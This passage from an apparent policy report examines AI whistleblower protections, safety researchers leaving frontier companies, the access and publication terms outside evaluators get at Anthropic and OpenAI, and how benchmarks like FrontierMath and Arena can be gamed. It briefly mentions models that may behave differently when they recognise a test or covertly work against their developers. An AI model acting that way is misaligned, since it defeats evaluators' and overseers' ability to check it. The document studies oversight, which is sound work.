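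The act's protection is narrow. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a contractor or salesperson who finds evidence of a catastrophic risk, or an economist with an unwelcome forecast of job losses. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or nonprofit evaluators, so it would not in itself have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, whatever they contained.

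Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the securities regulator, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against investors. The Act now covers Anthropic's employees, who could use it if they thought the company was misleading shareholders about a model's safety. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal, as current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

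The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, including those who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. However, it applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, and it offers little help to a researcher fired in San Francisco. In any country, a company can cut off a whistleblower's access to the evidence within hours, and she may need years and a good lawyer to win compensation.

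### Whether safety researchers should leave

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk surged, partly because AI companies' own chief executives also called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed the warning and stayed at the company. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

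The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged others to follow, in an open letter for Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use such a system morally. He admits that he once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and asks readers whether they are doing the same.

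Bengio concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in staff leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter is partly an appeal for recruits. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so at least some of those who leave could find well-funded work there.

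Part of the case for staying is what insiders can do. METR needed someone at OpenAI to answer its questions when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which would have carried less weight if outsiders had signed it. Even after they were dismissed, the three urged former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, which is hard to do after resigning.

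*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would take over if they left, and that they would share in enormous harm if they stayed. When a company can easily find someone nearly as good, one resignation does little to harm its safety work or to slow the company. Both effects grow as replacements become harder to find. Bengio's appeal makes most sense as a call for many people to leave together, because a company that can replace one expert may be unable to replace fifty.

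A researcher whose work mainly makes the next model easier to sell has less reason to stay than one who investigates incidents and can get the results published. The second researcher should still write down early what would make her leave, since her judgement may shift as her shares gain value.

Benton joined METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. He no longer needs Anthropic's permission to choose a project, but METR still needs the companies' agreement to get the kind of access he had as an employee.

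## Outside evaluators and the terms companies set for them

Outside evaluators can do little without the permission of the company whose models they test. The company normally decides who does the work, what they may see and how much they may publish.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious harm there. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face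 incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo therefore wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work from this, but its argument about timing is still sound.

### From one invitation to the next

The company chooses the evaluator and the topic, and it may also choose which of the evaluator's staff take part. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, explains that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible. But a company that picks its own evaluators can also favor those whose methods rarely find problems.

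Someone also has to pay for outside evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the results. An evaluator that accepts may still hope for another contract. Some evaluators decline payment. Transluce takes none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Evaluators that refuse fees must find money for salaries elsewhere, usually from philanthropists, some of whom have had stakes in AI companies.

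The company then decides what the evaluator can see. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it had the same kind of interface to the model that software developers use, a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. Transluce will see much more at OpenAI, including models' raw reasoning and records of earlier tests. It can ask for further access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

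Control over publication has changed most. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated both results from unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential, so evaluators could not explain their restrictions without permission. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several reports.

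Anthropic had similar powers until recently. It could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers its August 2026 report. The three METR researchers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed some wording and details of method but none of their conclusions. For the Mythos 5.2 test, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers of such a summary can't tell which sentences the company improved or softened.

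Finally, the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Suppose an evaluator hopes to examine a company's next four models, and believes that a harsh report would raise its risk of exclusion from 5 per cent to 30. If exclusion means losing all four examinations, the harsh report would reduce the number it can expect to carry out by one. A conscientious evaluator may feel this pressure more than a cynical one, because it expects to do some good with the access.

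There is some evidence that evaluators will criticise companies that give them access. In May, METR (2026) criticised the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found this evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. At least one critical review therefore did not end the relationship, but outsiders seldom hear when a company stops inviting an evaluator.

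### The pledge of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said Anthropic would start at once. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose pledges include working with outside auditors or evaluators.

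Anthropic named its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent a team of six and that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four evaluators, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects much of what OpenAI and these evaluators have said about the terms.

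| Company and evaluator | Scope | Duration | Redaction and publication | Interviews with staff | Access compared with an employee's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk assessments | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | No veto; for a report in November, Anthropic could redact anything non-public | About fifteen for the November report | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic |
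| Anthropic: SecureBio | Unclear; SecureBio specialises in biological risks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Tests of models and safeguards; alignment assessments | Investment planned over five years | No agreed rules yet | Evaluators should be able to speak directly to staff | Comparable in principle; details undecided |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Approved staff, under an attestation rule | Narrower |
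| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Narrower; mainly models and records from one run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public material; nothing on internal-only models | Unclear | "Not comparable", according to Transluce |

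OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise, which Korbak and colleagues had urged the company in October to keep. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to have real permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance may contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

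OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. His assessment seems fair, since Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access with "scoped rules", a phrase that would not fit an ordinary employee's job.

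Under the attestation rule, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitor's warnings for a week because most of them were false alarms. If Apollo finds the unanswered warnings in the records, it can report them. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but not how serious it was.

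The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong or repeat rumours. But interviews are most useful for matters that nobody wrote down, and the rule leaves the decision on those to the company. An evaluator could protect accuracy in other ways, such as by requiring a second witness.

Transluce also faces a large restriction on what it can publish. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on them, but the public will know less about internal models than about released ones, even though Apollo says outside scrutiny is most important for internal models.

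Goodfire has a different role, mainly helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A contractor can make a model safer, and OpenAI may learn more from Goodfire than from a stricter critic, but the public shouldn't treat Goodfire's work as an independent check.

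Similar doubts apply to Accenture, a consulting company that earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. This would pay for far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator has. But if much of Anthropic's money goes to Accenture, Accenture will have a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

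### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of what high access can achieve. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a company whose models improve their successors might advance faster than its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or a little over half a year of one person's time. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

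METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

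When METR included all developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the calculation had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but considered this very uncertain.

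Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

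Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how its researchers use AI would help competitors speed up, which would defeat the purpose of a safety assessment. But almost any useful fact about research could accelerate someone, so the same reason could justify redacting almost anything useful. Redaction on this scale is also new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted little that mattered to its conclusions. That report dealt mainly with whether AI agents might misbehave inside the companies, and such evidence may be less useful to a competitor than details of how to do research faster.

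Anthropic could have preferred either answer. A finding of rapid acceleration could alarm regulators, but it could also appeal to investors, and the assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is a simpler and stronger claim than METR's.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that outsiders could not have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public report in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated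 that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but METR could read both versions and was able to tell the public how close the judgement had been.

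METR disclosed that it took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, mostly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. That person had a reason not to offend Anthropic. The team amounted to only two and a half full-time posts, and readers cannot tell from the disclosure how much of the work that person did or whether someone else could have done it.

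### The open letter and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common terms. More than 100 people signed its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in September. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as leaders and staff of evaluation groups that would benefit from the practice. The letter asks for five conditions:

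1. Evaluators are independent and control their own reports. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
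4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to staff candidly one to one.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, which is more than the third condition allows, although it could probably have justified many of the same redactions as protecting intellectual property. OpenAI's terms for Transluce meet one part of that condition, because Transluce can take complaints directly to the board's committee. But Apollo can't meet the fifth condition while OpenAI decides which employees it may talk to.

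The letter points to a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators complete a checklist and publish it with their reports. They state, for example, whether the company had organisational or financial control over them, whether the company or a competitor owns a share of the evaluator, and whether anyone on the team also works for either. METR and SecureBio have begun to use the standard, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. METR (2025) reported that its own staff helped write AEF-1.

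### Objections to the evaluators' independence

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies gaps in AEF-1, the clearest of which concerns employment. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can answer no. METR gave that answer for its assessment of Anthropic, despite the job talks. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

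Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the document that accompanied its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model. Tom Cunningham, the economist who had accused OpenAI of drifting into advocacy, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. METR did not mention his earlier job at OpenAI in the report's checklist. Cunningham seems unlikely to have favoured OpenAI, but a grudge can also bias someone, and readers can consider either possibility only if they know about the job.

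AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not clearly rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that the investment has affected Goodfire's work. Still, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology would bar a panel member with a comparable tie from voting on a recommendation that the tie affected.

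Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These objections are harder to fix with a checklist. An evaluator could disclose that it hopes for another invitation, but readers would learn little from this, since nearly all evaluators do. Donors' stakes are easier to address, because an evaluator could ask its main donors what stakes they hold and publish the answers, or say that a donor refused to answer.

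To show how the gaps combine, he imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister and then takes money from the charity of one of its investors. The company offers him a job while he is evaluating it. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. The general requirement to disclose potential conflicts might, if the evaluator were honest, but a checklist is most useful for conflicts that people don't notice in themselves.

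An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), maps the ties between AI companies, philanthropists and the forum's members. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI and worked for the funder Longview Philanthropy before helping to found Guidelight, a forum member. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if former BP and Shell employees ran an inspectorate funded by the two companies' investors. He argues that the structure damages public trust even if every individual behaves well. These ties can support that claim, but they cannot show that any particular evaluation was wrong.

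*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its own question with "No". Gyges wrote it in September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, and makes four main arguments:

- METR's staff are too close to the people they would check. METR itself has acknowledged that some of them have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees.
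- METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands.
- It depends on the industry financially. It refuses cash but accepts tokens that could be worth millions of dollars, and it received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded.
- It has no power, since Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

These arguments vary in strength. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR all along, but admits that this is unproven. Having few staff matters less for a narrow question than for general supervision. METR's small team found a meaningful difference between the public and private versions of a report, but it could not have watched the whole company. Free tokens can't pay salaries, and METR would need many tokens to test a model under any arrangement. But an evaluator that relies on free tokens will find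 it harder to continue after a quarrel with the company that provides them.

The essay's strongest argument is about power. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR's staff can only publish. The essay also calls the comparison a malicious lie, but Gyges offers no evidence that Amodei intended to deceive anyone. Amodei may have meant only that banks tolerate outsiders in their offices.

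### How the evaluators respond

METR has previously said that it did not mean to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight of them. This answers the charge that METR has exaggerated its role, but companies and the public may still treat its work as an audit.

METR's main defence is its rules on money and disclosure. It refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and does its assessments for the companies without pay. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, tells staff to write down every potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is broader than the AEF-1 checklist and covers job talks, old friendships and donors. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess the outsider's answer. Gyges suggests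 that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would fix this at modest cost.

Apollo and Transluce care most about the right to describe the restrictions they work under. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce published its terms before starting work, and says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public accountability. This right is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were secret. It helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't give them the evidence missing from it.

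Evaluators with no ties would be hard to find, because most people who can judge a frontier model learned how at an AI company or in the small community around it. This is a good reason to allow former employees on a team, but a weaker one for keeping someone on an assessment while they negotiate a job with the company, since METR could have given that person other work for a few months.

### The comparison with financial audit

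The law makes financial auditors more independent than METR. Companies pay their auditors, usually much more than an AI company gives METR, so METR would be the more independent if payment were the only test.

A listed company in the United States can replace its auditor, but it must have its annual accounts audited. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of directors independent of management appoints the auditor and sets the fee. The company must promptly report a change of auditor and any recent serious disagreement with the old one. It is illegal for managers to mislead the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Under professional rules, an audit team member who discusses a job with the client must leave the audit until the talks are over. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict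 of interest.

An embedded evaluator has only the access that the company agreed to in a contract or promised in public. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would break a pledge and attract bad publicity, but it could keep selling its models. Some reformers therefore want someone other than the company to appoint evaluators.

Legal duties don't guarantee a good audit. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The firm had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Largely in response to such failures, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture and Goodfire face no equivalent ban when they combine evaluation with other business.

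Accountants also have detailed rules on matters such as when a company may count a sale as income, so two competent auditors should reach similar answers from the same records. AI evaluators have no comparable rules. METR's figures for the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and it would still have had no rule for choosing an analysis if a law had given it full access and a secure budget.

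## Who owns, funds and can game AI benchmarks

METR could get quite different answers from Anthropic's data depending on how it analysed them. A benchmark should avoid this problem, because everyone who runs it uses the same tasks and scoring rule. But companies can still influence the result by paying for the benchmark, seeing its questions early, testing many versions of a model in private, or choosing which scores to publish.

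Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of medical questions well, and a benchmark contains 100 such questions. A developer that pays for the benchmark might persuade its designers to replace 20 questions on children's doses, of which the model gets only six right, with questions about adults. The score would rise to about 68. The developer could also reach 68 by seeing 20 typical questions in advance and teaching the model the answers. Or it could submit ten equally good versions of the model. Their scores would differ by chance, and the highest would probably be about 68. Testing one version on ten similar benchmarks and publishing only the highest score would have the same effect. None of these methods would help patients who relied on the model.

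### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. The next month OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2 per cent. Epoch did not tell the public until around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

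Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch had been free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them didn't know. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

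OpenAI promised not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, but *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that the promise was only verbal. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such a promise. Even a company that keeps it could gain an advantage, for example by trying ten training methods and choosing the one that produces the best FrontierMath score.

To settle such doubts, Epoch was preparing a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that one Epoch official had implied that the set already existed while another said the team was still working on it. He also objected that OpenAI would own the questions and see them in advance. A company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them, so withholding the solutions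 makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Epoch AI later withheld some questions too. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the problems OpenAI had solutions to and for the rest. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Problems with solutions withheld | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
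|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

OpenAI had seen all the questions in Tiers 1–3 but none of the 20 withheld questions in Tier 4. In Tier 4, the model did better on the withheld problems. Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. These results are good evidence against large-scale cheating, but they can't rule out a small advantage. With only 53 withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant on the usual test.

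Scores can also depend on who runs the test. When Epoch tested the released version of o3, the model scored about 10 per cent, well below OpenAI's 25 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible innocent reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

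The benchmark also contained many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the total. The corrections were needed because a model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" that year among its work with OpenAI, so the company with perhaps the most to gain from the scores had some part in checking the test.

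In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 and called the tier saturated, meaning that it is now too easy to show differences between the best models. A model that could solve only the 28 problems OpenAI had seen would have scored at most 68 per cent on the corrected version, so early access can't explain most of Astra's result. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI's deal with Epoch "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which seems too strong. Epoch was wrong to keep the arrangement from its contributors, but the problems withheld from OpenAI still provided useful evidence.

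### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI lists its income in unusual detail on its *Funders* page. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96 per cent of the total from donations with a listed amount. This includes $22.7 million given in October 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have been clients, but the page doesn't list their fees. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, because it expects this to give it more money when its work matters most. It therefore stands to gain financially from enthusiasm about AI, which its benchmark results can affect.

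One case suggests that a developer's payment did not make its evaluator more lenient. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and gave it free use of the model. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on Tier 4, and disclosed that technical faults had affected eight of the 48 problems.

Epoch AI has changed how it funds and runs newer benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the pilot of a collection of unsolved problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* says that any company can pay for the software that checks solutions, but Epoch will not give anyone exclusive access. For Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems. The questions and code are public, and the answers could not have leaked because nobody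 knew them.

Each model in the Erdős benchmark gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five, or 7 per cent. The extra attempts raised the total cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000. Epoch reported both results but counts only the first as a score. A company could have published the five successes without mentioning the cost or the failed attempts. Epoch notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their own best mathematical results.

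### Chatbot Arena

Nobody can leak the questions in Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, because its users make them up. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its rankings became very influential. It calculates them with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating strength from contests between pairs:

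P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Here π is a positive number that represents a model's strength. If π is 2 for model A and 1 for model B, A should win two votes out of three. Arena converts these strengths into points, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies had tested many models under false names. Meta had 27 private variants in the main arena before it released Llama 4. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A company could see how its variants performed, release the best one, and leave the other scores unpublished.

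Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI. They disclose that Cohere had submitted models to Arena, and that they began the study after noticing one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They had a motive to find unfairness, but Arena, which holds most of the relevant data, had little reason to look for it.

Companies whose models appear more often also see more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. They count fully open-source models separately, and adding these brings the share of open models to 38.6 per cent, close to the 40.9 per cent Arena gave in its published reply. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often to give users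 a better experience, and that big companies often make those models.

To test how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons against a Meta model, while the version trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent, so it seems to have improved mainly on the kind of question people ask on Arena. Arena correctly replied that another AI model had judged the comparisons, so they can't show how much the training would have helped with human voters. The experiment still gives companies a good reason to want the data.

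### The best of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants. Chance will push some scores above the true level and others below it. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a single score has only a 2.3 per cent chance of landing more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46 per cent. On average, the highest score will be:

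Expected best score = true score + *c* × standard error

The first few variants help most, because *c* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with margins of error of about 20 points either way. That margin implies a standard error of about ten points, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by luck. Twenty points means only about three extra votes in a hundred against an equal opponent, but it can change the ranking, as four other models ranked between Singh's two copies.

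Arena says the two scores were within the normal range of error and that private testing would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure fits the same formula with a standard error of about five. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena is right that these larger numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

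The lucky part of a score shrinks as new people vote. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 20 points will fall to about 12. If it uses only the new votes, the gain will disappear. Real variants also differ in quality, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply skipped what he considered the study's most interesting point, that companies can test dozens of models and hide the scores of all but one.

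A variant can also win votes without being more useful. Meta's first Llama 4 entry was an experimental version, and the leaderboard said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit", referring to the use of different models for different benchmarks.

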